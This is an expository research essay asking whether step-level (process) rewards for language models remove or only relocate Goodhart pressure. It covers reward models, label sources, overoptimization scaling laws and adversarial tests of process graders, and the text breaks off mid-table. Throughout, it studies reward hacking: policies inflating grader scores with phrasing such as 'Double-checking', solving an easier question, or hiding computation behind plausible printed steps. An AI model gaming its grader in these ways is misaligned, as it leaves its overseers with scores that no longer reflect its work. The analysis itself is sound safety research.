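# Do step-level rewards remove Goodhart pressure or relocate it?

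## Outcome rewards, step rewards and how models are trained on them

Developers can train a large language model with rewards. The model writes an answer, the answer receives a score, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. This happens after pretraining, the long first phase in which the model learns to predict ordinary text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides the later training into imitation of example answers, training on human preferences, and the newest method, training on tasks whose results a program can check.

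The policy is the model being trained, which generates the next piece of text from the text so far. Given a math problem, it writes a solution consisting of steps and a final answer. An outcome reward depends only on the final result. A step reward, often called a process reward, assigns a number to each step. The grader that assigns the numbers may be a person, a program or another trained model.

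### One problem, three solutions

A library receives 4 boxes of 15 books, gives 12 of the books to a school and divides the rest equally among 6 shelves. How many books go on each shelf? The answer is 8. Here are three invented solutions, with each step's reward in brackets. They follow the common convention that every step after the first mistake counts as wrong.

| | Solution A | Solution B | Solution C |
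|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 4 × 15 = 60 books (1) | 4 × 15 = 60 books (1) | 4 × 15 = 60 books (1) |
| Step 2 | 60 − 12 = 48 remain (1) | 60 − 12 = 54 remain (0) | 60 − 12 = 48 remain (1) |
| Step 3 | 48 ÷ 6 = 8 (1) | 54 ÷ 6 = 8 (0) | 48 ÷ 6 = 9 (0) |
| Step 4 | Each shelf gets 8 (1) | Each shelf gets 8 (0) | Each shelf gets 9 (0) |
| Outcome reward | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Solution B contains two errors that cancel, so a program that compares final answers gives it the same reward as solution A. Solution C gets a reward of zero, which doesn't show where its error is. The step rewards distinguish A from B and locate the error in C.

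In the notation of the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the outcome reward is 1 if a verifier accepts the answer and 0 otherwise. The process reward is the sum r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T over the T steps, where each term depends on the problem and the steps so far. By that sum, A scores 4, B scores 1 and C scores 2, so the solution with the wrong answer scores higher than one with the right answer.

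Cases like solution B occur in practice. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) give an example from a model they trained only on final answers. In the problem, a man goes out three times a day and changes his face mask twice each time, and the model has to work out how many masks he uses in two days. It correctly multiplies 3 by 2, then writes that "there are 2 days in a day", and still reaches the correct answer, 12.

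### Origin of the distinction

The terms come from a few pieces of work from 2022 and 2023. *Supervise process, not outcomes* (Stuhlmüller and Byun, 2022), a post from the research organisation Ought, placed machine learning systems on a spectrum. At one end, developers optimize a whole system for its final results. At the other, people break the task into pieces they understand and supervise the reasoning directly. Engineers trusted the James Webb Space Telescope, for example, because they understood its plan and its modules, not because they had seen similar telescopes succeed. The post recommended supervising process partly because people would then not have to worry about a system gaming its outcome measures. Ought credited most of the ideas to Paul Christiano and Jonathan Uesato.

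Later in 2022, Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind ran the first thorough experimental comparison of outcome and step rewards on a language task, using grade-school word problems. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), from OpenAI, used harder mathematics and far more human labels. Both groups studied written reasoning, but the distinction applies to any sequence of actions. For a model that operates a computer, a step could be a single command.

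### Two ways to use a reward

Best-of-N selection does not change the model. The policy generates N solutions to the same problem, the grader scores them, and only the highest-scoring one is kept. Solutions A and B tie when graded by the answer key, but A wins when graded by steps. To rank solutions by their steps, someone must choose an aggregation rule, the formula that combines a solution's step scores into one number. Lightman and colleagues multiplied the scores, while other groups use the lowest score.

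Lightman and colleagues used step labels to train a grader, which they used only for best-of-N selection. The model that wrote the solutions received no reinforcement learning from the grader. OpenAI's public announcement of the work, *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), is easy to misread on this point because it describes a model trained "by rewarding each correct step of reasoning".

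Reinforcement learning does change the model. The policy writes solutions, the grader scores them, an algorithm shifts the policy toward what scored well, and the cycle repeats with the updated policy. The algorithm in *DeepSeekMath* (2024) can use either outcome or step rewards. For each question, the policy writes a group of solutions (64 in that paper), and the algorithm compares each reward with the group's average. If the group were just A, B and C, the outcome rewards would be 1, 1 and 0. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation turns these into +0.71, +0.71 and −1.41. Every token (a short piece of text) in a solution receives that solution's number. Training makes tokens with positive numbers more likely and tokens with negative numbers less likely. The false line "60 − 12 = 54" therefore gets +0.71, like everything else in solution B.

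With step rewards, the algorithm normalizes all twelve step scores together, then gives each token the sum of the normalized scores for its own step and all later ones. Now the false line gets −3.55. The first step is identical in all three solutions, but it gets +3.38 in A, −2.70 in B and −0.68 in C, which sum to zero. A correct step can therefore get a negative number because of the scores of later steps.

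Uesato and colleagues used step rewards differently. For each step, the policy wrote 96 candidates, and the solution continued from the one the grader scored highest. They then trained the policy to imitate the solutions built this way. Scores for later steps did not affect which earlier steps were chosen.

Reinforcement learning puts more optimization pressure on the grader than best-of-N selection does. Best-of-N can only pick among solutions that the original policy already writes. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives its distance from that policy as log N − (N − 1)/N, so increasing N from 1,000 to 60,000 raises the distance only from about 6 to about 10. In reinforcement learning, each update starts from the policy that the last one produced, so the drift accumulates. The policy can end up writing text that the original would almost never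 have written and on which nobody has tested the grader.

The distance in that formula is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Developers often subtract a penalty proportional to this divergence from the reward to keep the policy near its starting point. *DeepSeekMath* also describes retraining the grader on fresh solutions as the policy changes, because the old grader may no longer be good enough.

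### Trained graders and their labels

An answer key is enough for practice problems, but there is no key for the problems users bring, and a simple program cannot check a sentence of ordinary reasoning. Developers therefore train models to do the grading. An outcome reward model (ORM) predicts whether a solution's final answer is correct. Its training labels are easy to produce, because developers can sample many solutions to problems with known answers and mark each one right or wrong by its final answer. Solution B goes into that training set as a correct example.

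A process reward model (PRM) scores each step. In the formulation of *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026), it takes the problem and the steps through the current one and outputs a number between 0 and 1. Training penalizes the distance between that number and a label. If the PRM outputs 0.9, the usual penalty (cross-entropy) is 0.11 when the label is "correct" and 2.30 when it is "incorrect". In *A Survey of Process Reward Models*, Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) report that PRMs are also used outside mathematics, including in code, robotics and agents.

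A PRM learns about steps only from its labels. *Unveiling Chain of Step Reasoning for Vision-Language Models with Fine-grained Rewards* (2025) lists three mainstream sources of these labels: people, Monte Carlo estimation, and a language model acting as judge.

Some step labels come from human annotators. Uesato and colleagues showed annotators a problem, a reference solution and a model's solution, and asked them to mark the first step with a major mistake, if there was one. A major mistake was a false statement or a step that the solver would have to undo to reach the right solution. All steps before the mark counted as correct and the rest as incorrect. This gave 9,856 step labels on 1,560 solutions. Lightman and colleagues collected about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. Their annotators graded a step positive if it was correct and advanced the solution, neutral if it was correct but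 did not advance the solution, and negative otherwise. For most of the dataset, they stopped at the first negative step. Labelling by hand is slow and expensive, and advanced problems need annotators who can follow the mathematics.

In *Math-Shepherd*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) labeled steps using Monte Carlo rollouts instead of human annotators. They cut a solution off after a given step and had a second model, the completer, finish it several times (eight in their experiments). The soft label is the fraction of these continuations that reached the known answer. The hard label is 1 if at least one did, and 0 otherwise.

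Step 2 of solution B falsely claims that 54 books remain. If six of the eight continuations divide 54 by 6 and answer 9, while two redo the subtraction and answer 8, the step's soft label is 0.25. Its hard label is 1, the same as for a flawless step. A rollout label estimates the outcome, without anyone judging whether the step is valid. According to *SCAN* (2025), a PRM trained on such labels estimates only the completer's potential to reach the right answer from that step. A stronger or weaker completer would therefore give the same step a different label.

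**A model as judge.** A developer gives a language model the problem and the solution, and asks it whether each step is correct. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) used a 72-billion-parameter model to label 860,000 solutions this way, and also labelled them by rollouts. It kept only the solutions for which both methods put the error in the same place. About 40% remained, so the two methods often disagree. A judge does at least assess whether each step is valid, but any mistakes it makes in reading the mathematics end up in the labels.

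### Two questions behind one number

A PRM's score of 0.8 can indicate how likely a step is to be correct, given what precedes it, or how likely the solution is to succeed from that step, which also depends on who continues it. Zhang and colleagues reserve the name PRM for models that judge correctness and call models that predict success value models. In their view, training a PRM on rollout labels brings the value model's principles into it. Wang and colleagues explicitly chose to predict success, defining a step's quality as its potential to lead to the correct answer.

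A step's validity doesn't determine the chance of reaching the right final answer. A valid first step on a very hard problem may leave only a small chance of success, and a false step may leave a large one if the completer usually repairs it. A grader can also score every step without assessing validity. The ORM of Uesato and colleagues did this by estimating, after each step, the probability that the final answer would be right.

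*Rewarding Progress* (2024) proposes another variant, which rewards each step according to how much it changes the likelihood of success. After step 2 of solution A, the remark "48 is four dozen" would be correct and leave the chance of success high, but its progress score would be about zero.

### Goodhart's law and reward hacking

Goodhart's law entered machine learning from economics. Gao and colleagues give it as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) illustrates it with an office-cleaning robot. The robot's success at cleaning is ordinarily proportional to the bleach it uses, so a designer might reward bleach use. A robot trained hard on that reward may pour bleach down the drain. Bleach use is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the true objective of a clean office, and the correlation between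 them breaks down once the robot is trained to increase the proxy. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) uses the word overoptimization for the extreme case, in which further gains in the proxy strictly lower the true reward.

Reward hacking means getting a high reward in a way that fails the true objective. Amodei and colleagues give an example with the same robot but a different reward. If the robot earns reward for not seeing any mess, it can close its eyes instead of cleaning. Solution B also fits the definition, since it gets the full outcome reward with invalid arithmetic. One such solution is an accident, but the outcome-based update above gives every token in it a positive number, including the false subtraction.

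## The argument that a step score is still a proxy

Two of the works that made step rewards well known also recommended them for safety reasons. Ought argued that nobody can fully specify a long-term objective, such as avoiding every side effect that people would dislike if they understood it. Developers instead reward proxies, which don't fully separate what is good from what seems good. As systems become more capable, more effort goes into raising scores on these proxies. If the easiest way to raise them is to corrupt a sensor or an institution, some system will eventually do that.

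Under Ought's remedy, developers accept each component of a system because there are good arguments that it does its own job, which leaves no measured result to game. Ought heads this argument "Supervising process is safety by construction", but claims only that developers "may be able to avoid this failure mode". Their chances improve if they can limit the computation and intermediate results that nobody can interpret. Ought also concedes that neural networks always depend on outcomes to some extent, because training tunes every layer for how well the whole network performs.

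Lightman and colleagues made a stronger claim, calling step supervision "inherently safer" because it "directly rewards an aligned chain-of-thought", whereas outcome rewards use results as a proxy for good behaviour. A chain of thought is a model's written reasoning, and "aligned" here means that it follows a process people endorse. They warned that models rewarded for outcomes could, in the worst case, learn to exploit the reward and become misaligned. Their experiments didn't test whether step rewards prevent this, because they used the grader only to choose among finished solutions. Their introduction also says that a system relying on a trained reward model is only as reliable as that model, which is the starting point for the argument that a step score is still a proxy.

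The dispute is about the word "directly". In that project, people labelled individual steps, and a model learned to predict their labels. If a developer trained a policy on those predictions, the reward would only approximate the labels, which themselves only approximate whether the reasoning is valid.

### The objection in four premises

1. Training changes the policy only through the score.
2. The grader computes the score from text, namely the problem and the steps written so far.
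3. For some text that the policy can produce, the score is too high.
4. The stronger the optimization, the more the policy shifts toward high-scoring text, including text whose score is too high.

The first premise follows from how reinforcement learning works. A KL penalty also pulls the policy toward its starting point, but it carries no information about which steps are valid. The second premise is true of both PRMs and human readers.

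Premise 3 is about a particular grader and a particular policy, so it needs evidence in each case, but there is a general reason to expect it to hold. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), superficial signs of quality dominate the score once optimization has moved a policy far from the text the grader learned from. *VeriGate* (2026) likewise warns that policies trained directly on PRM scores can exploit systematic artifacts.

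Suppose that in a PRM's training data, most steps beginning with "Double-checking" were correct. The PRM might then give the false line "60 − 12 = 54" a score of 0.1, but "Double-checking, 60 − 12 = 54, as expected" a score of 0.6. A policy that can't yet subtract reliably can still learn to raise its score by adding those words.

Premise 4 needs a qualification. If valid steps already receive the maximum score, an invalid step can at best tie with them, and training gives it no advantage. The risk that training favors invalid steps is greatest on problems the policy can't solve, where a convincing invalid step may be the only high-scoring step it can produce.

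### Each step as an outcome

Byrnes (2023) raises a similar objection in *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA* by asking how the AI produces the text. He imagines an AI whose task is to make cheaper lidar, the laser sensors used in cars. It alternates between thinking for a while and printing its next step. People audit some of the printouts and use their judgments as the training signal.

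Each printout is the outcome of a stretch of computation that nobody observed, so a reward for the printout is an outcome reward for that computation, even if the printouts alone look like a process. Byrnes wrote that calling this "process-based" is "almost a shell game". On this view, step rewards still reward outcomes, but smaller and more frequent ones.

This adds to the second premise. The grader has no direct access to whether a step is valid, and it also can't see how the policy arrived at the step. How much this matters depends on how much of the policy's computation is hidden. Byrnes discusses Holden Karnofsky's version of the proposal, which would allow five hours of unobserved brainstorming before a single printout. He sets aside Ought's version, noting that it seems to rely on restricting such hidden computation. His objection therefore has less force against a system that does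 little computation between one short line and the next. He also grants that auditing printouts trains an AI to propose steps that look better to people than they are, but he accepts Karnofsky's argument that this kind of exploit doesn't end in catastrophe.

### Three readings of the objection

Critics can mean three different things when they say that a step score is "still a proxy".

| Reading | Claim | What it requires |
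|---|---|---|
| Weak | A step score is a proxy for valid reasoning | Training uses only a score, and the grader computes it from text |
| Middle | Some optimization pressure goes into the grader's errors | In addition, some text within the policy's reach scores too high, and stronger optimization favours it |
| Strong | The total harm is the same as under outcome rewards | In addition, the step grader's errors do as much damage as the flaws of the outcome reward |

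The weak reading is enough to refute the contrast Lightman and colleagues drew, because both kinds of reward rely on a proxy. But it doesn't help a developer choose between the two kinds, since it applies equally to an excellent grader and a terrible one.

The middle reading depends on all four premises. On this reading, some invalid steps will become more common under training, but the reasoning as a whole could get better or worse.

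The strong reading, that step rewards and outcome rewards do equal harm, does not follow from the four premises. None of them is about outcome rewards, and showing equal harm requires comparing the errors of both kinds of reward.

*General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) comes close to the strong reading in its account of standard repairs. Correcting a grader's bias toward long answers, for example, narrows the gap between proxy and true objective only on the dimension the designer anticipated. KL penalties, clipped rewards and early stopping limit the total gain but don't separate real progress from hacking. The paper proposes scoring several dimensions separately. It acknowledges that a policy could still exploit such a reward, but argues that the resulting imbalance between dimensions would be visible. Relocating the pressure can therefore be useful if the new exploits are easier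 to detect.

### How selection divides between value and error

A simple model, not meant to describe any real grader, illustrates the comparison. Suppose each response's score is its true value plus an error, where value and error are independent and normally distributed with mean zero. Best-of-N selection with N = 100 picks the highest of 100 scores, which is on average about 2.51 standard deviations above the mean.

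Suppose value and error both have a standard deviation of 1. Variances add, so the score has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41, and the winning score averages 2.51 × 1.41 = 3.55. Gao and colleagues give the rule for dividing that number:

expected value = score × (variance of value) / (variance of value + variance of error)

Value and error have equal variance here, so the winning response gains about 1.77 in each. If the error's standard deviation is 0.5, value accounts for 1/1.25, or 80%, of the variance. The winning score then falls to 2.80, of which 2.24 is value and 0.56 is error.

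| Standard deviation of error | Winning score | Gain in value | Gain in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.51 | 2.51 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 2.80 | 2.24 | 0.56 |
| 1 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.77 |
| 2 | 5.61 | 1.12 | 4.49 |

The middle reading is true in every row except the first. The strong reading is true only if changing the grader doesn't change the spread of the errors. Suppose a developer replaces an answer key with a step grader, so that errors come from persuasive phrasing instead of lucky answers. If the spread stays the same, the developer has only relocated the pressure, and the winning response is no better than before. If the spread halves from 1 to 0.5, the developer has also reduced the pressure, since the error in the winning response falls by about two thirds and its true value rises.

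The worst grader in the table produces the highest winning score, so a high score is not evidence of a good grader. How the winning score divides between value and error also depends on how much the responses differ in true value. If the standard deviation of the error stays at 1 but that of the value falls to 0.5, the winning response gains only 0.56 in value and 2.24 in error. A grader that worked well on varied responses can therefore do badly once training has made them similar in quality.

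More selection never lowers value in this model. With 10,000 responses instead of 100, and both standard deviations at 1, value and error each gain about 2.72. Goodhart's law appears here only as a gap between the score and the value.

### Heavy-tailed errors

That reassuring result depends on the shape of the error distribution. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies errors with heavy tails, meaning that the probability of an error larger than x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x. Extreme errors are rare in this case, but not vanishingly rare. Financial returns are a familiar example of a heavy-tailed quantity.

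Write V for value and X for error, and keep only responses whose score X + V is at least some threshold t. Kwa and colleagues proved two contrasting results for independent V and X as t grows:

- If X is heavy-tailed (in a slightly stronger sense than the definition above) and V has a sufficiently lighter tail, the expected value of the selected responses approaches the ordinary average of V. All the selection achieves nothing.
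- If the tail of X falls off faster than any exponential, and V has a finite mean and no upper limit, the expected value of the selected responses grows without bound.

When errors are heavy-tailed, a very high score is by far most likely to come from one enormous error on an ordinary response. Normally distributed errors are so unlikely to be enormous that a very high score usually means the response is also good.

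A KL penalty doesn't solve the problem. If the starting policy's rewards are heavy-tailed, then for any target average reward and any KL limit, some policy reaches the target within the limit. The proof uses a policy that raises the probability of rewards above t to about c/t, which adds about c to the average. For example, if one response in a thousand has a reward above 1,000, those responses add about 1. As t grows with c fixed, the KL divergence shrinks toward zero, so a policy can have a huge average reward while behaving almost exactly like the original.

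Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward prevents this kind of failure, so the main question for step rewards is whether the scores are bounded. A PRM that outputs a number between 0 and 1 can't make an enormous error on a single step, and the product or minimum of such scores also stays between 0 and 1. A sum can grow with the number of steps, and some graders' scores have no upper limit. Bounded scores still allow ordinary reward hacking, because a false step that scores 1 gets as much reward as any true step.

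The favourable result also requires errors to be independent of value. Kwa and colleagues give a counterexample in which the error averages zero at every level of value, but only responses with values between −1 and 1 have any error. The highest scores then come almost entirely from those responses, so the expected value can't grow without limit. A step grader would have the same problem if it scored excellent and terrible steps accurately but its scores for mediocre steps varied widely. Strong selection would then favour mediocre steps that happened to score well.

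Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, neither of them a PRM, to see which case applies in practice. They scored 30,000 random token sequences and 16,000 sequences written by a chat model, and searched for inputs with unusually high rewards. The reward distributions looked mostly light-tailed, although one plot was ambiguous. Gao and colleagues had nevertheless seen true performance fall under optimization, so Kwa and colleagues suspect that errors and value are not independent in real reward models.

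### What an unhackable proxy would require

A grader with errors could still be safe to optimize if raising its score never lowered the true objective. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when that is possible. They call two reward functions hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains two policies that the functions rank in opposite orders, not counting ties. A reward function is trivial if it gives every policy in the set the same value, and two are equivalent if they rank all the policies identically.

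Their main theorem is that, in any environment with finitely many states and actions, if the set of policies contains an open set, then any two reward functions that are unhackable and non-trivial on it are equivalent on it. A set contains an open set if it includes some policy and every policy reachable by a small enough change to that policy's action probabilities. This is true of the set of all policies whose choices depend only on the current state. It is also true of the set of all such policies within a fixed margin of the best one, so discarding bad policies doesn't avoid this result.

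The library problem shows why probabilities matter. Suppose the designers want valid reasoning with a correct answer, so solution A is worth 1 and solutions B and C are worth 0. Summed step rewards give A, B and C scores of 4, 1 and 2. If each policy must always write the same solution, the score and the true objective never rank two policies in opposite orders, because the true objective ties B with C. The rankings can reverse once policies mix solutions. A policy that always writes C scores 2 and has a true value of 0, while one that writes A 30% of the time and B the rest scores 1.9 and has a true value of 0.3. Training on the score would favour the policy that always writes C.

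The outcome reward, which gives A, B and C scores of 1, 1 and 0, fails in the same way. Always writing B scores 1 and is worth 0, while an even mixture of A and C scores 0.5 and is worth 0.5. The theorem supports the weak reading for both kinds of reward and can't rank them, because a proxy counts as hackable whether it reverses the true reward's ranking of policies often or very rarely. Skalse and colleagues proved that some proxies for a finite set of policies are unhackable without being trivial or equivalent to the true reward, provided the policies don't all behave identically. They also point out that a hackable reward doesn't guarantee hacking, because training may never reach the policies on which the two rewards disagree.

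### Overoptimization curves and their successors

The question of how much damage imperfect graders do in practice has a longer experimental history for whole responses than for steps. In 2022, Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" standard in place of human judgment. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its preferences, and optimized policies against these proxies while tracking the gold score. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, two formulas fitted the results:

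- for best-of-N selection, gold score = d(α − βd)
- for reinforcement learning, gold score = d(α − β log d)

Both curves rise and then fall. The best-of-N curve peaks at d = α/(2β), with a height of α²/(4β). If β halves and α stays the same, the policy can move twice as far before performance declines, and it gains twice as much by then. Larger reward models had smaller β, and more training data also gave better gold scores with less overoptimization. These results count against the strong reading, at least for graders of whole responses, because the harm varied with the grader's quality.

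Independent normal noise can't produce the decline itself. Gao and colleagues attribute it mainly to extremal Goodhart, in which a pattern that holds in the grader's training data breaks down outside it. For example, if longer answers were better within the usual range, the grader could learn to reward length, and the policy could then write answers too long to be useful. They expected their formulas might fail for policies capable enough to manipulate the grader deliberately.

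Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that the overoptimization formula for reinforcement learning also fits methods that train a policy on preferences without a separate reward model. Removing the separate reward model therefore did not eliminate overoptimization. Correcting for length did not eliminate it either, and might have made it worse.

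In September 2026, Aouad and colleagues added the amount of training data to the theory. In their model, a grader learns from M comparisons between responses, the policy may move a KL distance of at most K, and true rewards have standard deviation σ. The gain in true reward is then at most

σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where p is the fraction of responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Whichever of K and the logarithm is smaller sets the limit. If the data is scarce, letting the policy move further can't raise the ceiling, and may lead to overoptimization.

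They tested the predicted effect of data using a gold model with 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For their smallest graders, with noise-free labels and best-of-N selection, the peak gain closely followed the square root of log M (R² = 0.992). A plain logarithm fitted almost as well (0.990), so the evidence is much stronger for slow growth than for the exact formula. With p = 1, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises the theoretical ceiling by only about 37%. More labels make a grader safer to optimize against, but with steeply diminishing returns. The same numbers may not apply to step labels, which contain different information from comparisons between whole responses.

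### Does measuring more qualities reduce the distortion?

Step rewards add measurements, so it matters whether more measurement helps. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, adapted an economic model of employees whose employer can measure only part of their work. In their model, an AI system divides a fixed budget of effort among N qualities, such as accuracy, clarity and honesty, with diminishing returns on each. The evaluation covers only K of these qualities, where K is smaller than N.

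The designers give quality i a weight wᵢ, and the evaluation rewards it with weight rᵢ if it is measured. A number λ between 0 and 1 describes how far the reward drives behaviour, rather than the designers' own objective, which the system has partly absorbed. The system therefore acts as if a measured quality had weight λrᵢ + (1 − λ)wᵢ and an unmeasured one had weight (1 − λ)wᵢ. Wang and Huang conclude that unmeasured qualities receive no more effort than the designers would choose, and usually less, with the effort going to measured qualities instead. They also conclude that the result is always worse than the best possible one.

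The proposition establishes only that some loss remains while K is below N, which is not enough to support the strong reading. Wang and Huang say that designers can reduce the loss by measuring more, but they don't prove that every additional measurement helps. It does help in a special case with ten equally important qualities, where each measured quality is rewarded at its true weight and the amount produced is the square root of the effort spent on it. The table gives the loss in this case as a percentage of the best achievable total.

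| Qualities measured, out of 10 | Loss if λ = 0.9 | Loss if λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42.5% | 3.5% |
| 3 | 33.2% | 5.7% |
| 5 | 22.6% | 5.1% |
| 9 | 4.1% | 1.2% |

In this special case, the loss starts to fall once the measured fraction K/N exceeds (1 − λ)/(2 − λ). When reward dominates behaviour, as at λ = 0.9, that threshold is about 9%, so every measurement after the first helps. At λ = 0.5 the threshold is one third, and the first few measurements increase the loss by drawing effort away from everything else. The model is therefore evidence against the claim that total harm stays constant under strong training, the situation that worries critics.

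This helps the case for step rewards only so far, because the table assumes that the evaluation weights each quality correctly. In the full model with identical production functions, a quality whose reward weight exceeds its true weight receives too much effort, which is how Wang and Huang explain overlong answers. A step grader that measures validity but also rewards a confident tone would add a harmful incentive along with the useful measurement.

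The other condition is that step scores cover more qualities. Wang and Huang argue that a single overall score counts as one dimension, however complex the grader. That would seem to apply to any step scores that training adds into one total. But their own equations also combine the measured qualities into a single weighted sum. The relevant quantity in those equations is the number of qualities that affect the reward, and a step grader that detects the cancelling errors in solution B responds to a quality that the answer key misses.

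Coverage is harder to maintain for systems that use tools. Wang and Huang assume that each tool adds at least one quality to check, and that a fixed fraction of the pairs of tools add another, such as whether one tool's output is a suitable input for the other. If every pair matters, 10 tools create at least 55 qualities and 20 tools create at least 210. Unless spending on evaluation grows as fast as the number of pairs, the fraction of qualities measured shrinks toward zero. Grading every command separately would still leave the qualities that depend on pairs of tools unmeasured.

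## What step graders reward when a model is trained against them

The objection holds in practice only if a grader scores some bad text too highly and training leads the policy to that text. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) tested both conditions on open PRMs for mathematics. They edited existing solutions, searched for text that raises the score of flawed ones, and trained a policy on the score alone.

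Their graders came from two families. The Skywork PRMs, with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters, estimate the chance that a solution will succeed, so the last step's score served as the score for the whole solution. Zhang and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen PRM on their filtered labels. It locates the first error, so the lowest step score served as the solution's score.

### Edited solutions

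The solutions came from ProcessBench, a benchmark in which people marked the first wrong step of each solution. GPT-4o, a general language model from OpenAI, made eight kinds of edit to them. The table gives the mean change in score, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Edit | Qwen PRM (7B) | Skywork PRM (7B) |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| More words | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Fewer words | −0.01 | −0.04 |
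| Reordering within a step | −0.03 | −0.02 |
| Different numbers in the question | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Invented assumption in the solution | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Solution paired with another question | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Question deleted | −0.07 | −0.20 |

The first four edits don't change the mathematics, and neither grader's scores change much. To alter the numbers, GPT-4o changed the distance a man walks to work from 3 miles to 8 in the question, while the solution still used 3. The Qwen PRM usually penalizes this heavily. It is much more lenient when the same solution appears under a question about the length of a rope, although the solution is no more useful to the person asking. This is possibly because the altered number directly contradicts the first step, whereas under the rope question the steps about walking are still correct arithmetic. A policy could exploit this leniency by correctly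 solving an easier question than the one it was given.

A simpler explanation for the Skywork PRM's weak reaction to invented assumptions is that they can leave the answer unchanged. In one example, the edited solution to a remainder problem assumes for no reason that two numbers are greater than 20. If the later steps don't use the assumption, the answer is still right, so a grader that estimates the chance of a correct answer should lower its score only slightly, even though the step is invalid.

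Tiwari and colleagues conclude that current PRMs are "fluency detectors" and not verifiers of reasoning. That description fits the Qwen PRM badly, since the model ignores changes of style and reacts strongly to wrong numbers. Its reactions to invented assumptions are uneven, with many score changes at −1 and many others near zero, so it catches some completely and misses others. Tiwari and colleagues also write that the Skywork PRM reliably penalizes mismatched questions, with score changes that peak around −0.8. But its mean change is −0.20, smaller than the Qwen PRM's, so "reliably" is hard to defend.

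### How much graders rely on the question

A year earlier, in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) ran similar tests on the Skywork PRMs and on two graders built on Llama 3.1, one PRM and one ORM. Deleting the question generally changed the scores less than altering its numbers, swapping it for another question or cutting out solution steps.

They also measured how these edits affect best-of-N selection. The table shows average accuracy over four mathematics benchmarks when the grader sees the full input, no question, or the wrong question.

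| Policy and grader | One solution, no selection | Full input | Question deleted | Question swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B, Skywork PRM 1.5B, N = 16 | 64.4% | 66.5% | 66.1% | 65.4% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, Llama-based PRM, N = 8 | 24.8% | 33.0% | 31.1% | 23.2% |

The Llama-based PRM keeps most of its benefit when the question is removed, but given the wrong question, it selects worse solutions than those obtained without selection. Xu and colleagues infer that graders measure whether a solution is coherent, not whether it follows from the problem.

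Their evidence supports a narrower claim. Solutions usually repeat the facts they use, so a reader who saw only solution C to the library problem could still find the error in "48 ÷ 6 = 9", but couldn't tell whether the library had received 4 boxes or 5. Deleting the question therefore does little harm as long as most errors are internal to the solution. Graders do worse when the question is swapped for another, which shows that they use the question when they have one. The finding doesn't carry over to every test, because in the measurements of Tiwari and colleagues, deleting the question hurt the larger Skywork PRM as much as swapping it.

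The gap matters more when the grader is used to train a model than when it is used to select among solutions. An ordinary policy rarely misstates the question and then reasons flawlessly, but reinforcement learning can make that combination common if it scores well.

### What the labels teach

Some of these blind spots come from the training labels, since a hard rollout label counts a flawed step as correct if one of eight continuations repairs it. Zhang and colleagues measured the effect on the 521 ProcessBench solutions that, like solution B, have a right answer and at least one wrong step. They trained two graders from the same 7-billion-parameter model. The grader trained on rollout labels from *Math-Shepherd* found the wrong step in 3.8% of cases, averaged over four problem sets, while the grader trained on Lightman and colleagues' human labels found it in 38.2%. Skywork's 7-billion-parameter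 PRM found it in 27.8% and the Qwen PRM in 53.9%. The averages are rough because one of the four sets has only seven such solutions, but the difference between the two kinds of label is large.

Zhang and colleagues made rollout labels stricter by requiring more of the eight continuations to succeed before a step counted as correct, but the resulting graders got worse as the threshold rose. This is probably because continuations often fail on hard problems even when the step is valid, so a strict threshold marks many valid steps as wrong.

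Best-of-N tests can hide the problem, because they count only final answers. A grader that accepts solution B gets full credit for choosing it. Zhang and colleagues found that the ranking of label sources reversed between the two kinds of test:

| Source of step labels | Labelled solutions | Accuracy in best-of-8 | Score for locating errors (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts | 860,000 | 65.9% | 40.1 |
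| Language model as judge | 860,000 | 65.3% | 46.5 |
| People | 264,000 | 64.9% | 56.5 |

The F1 score here is the harmonic mean of accuracy on flawed solutions and accuracy on flawless ones. The best-of-8 differences are small, but a developer who chose a grader by that column would choose the one worst at finding errors. For four of the open PRMs Zhang and colleagues examined, the lowest step score fell on the final step in more than 40% of solutions. That step usually states the answer, so these graders function partly as ORMs.

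Human labels have their own bias. In *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) point out that 73.1% of the labelled steps in Lightman and colleagues' dataset are correct, but only 14.2% of the complete solutions are. A grader trained on such data in the usual way learns to favour the label "correct". Their comparison on PRMBench, a benchmark of step errors, includes ThinkPRM and GenPRM, newer graders that write an analysis before giving a verdict.

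| Grader | Valid steps accepted | Invalid steps rejected |
|---|---|---|
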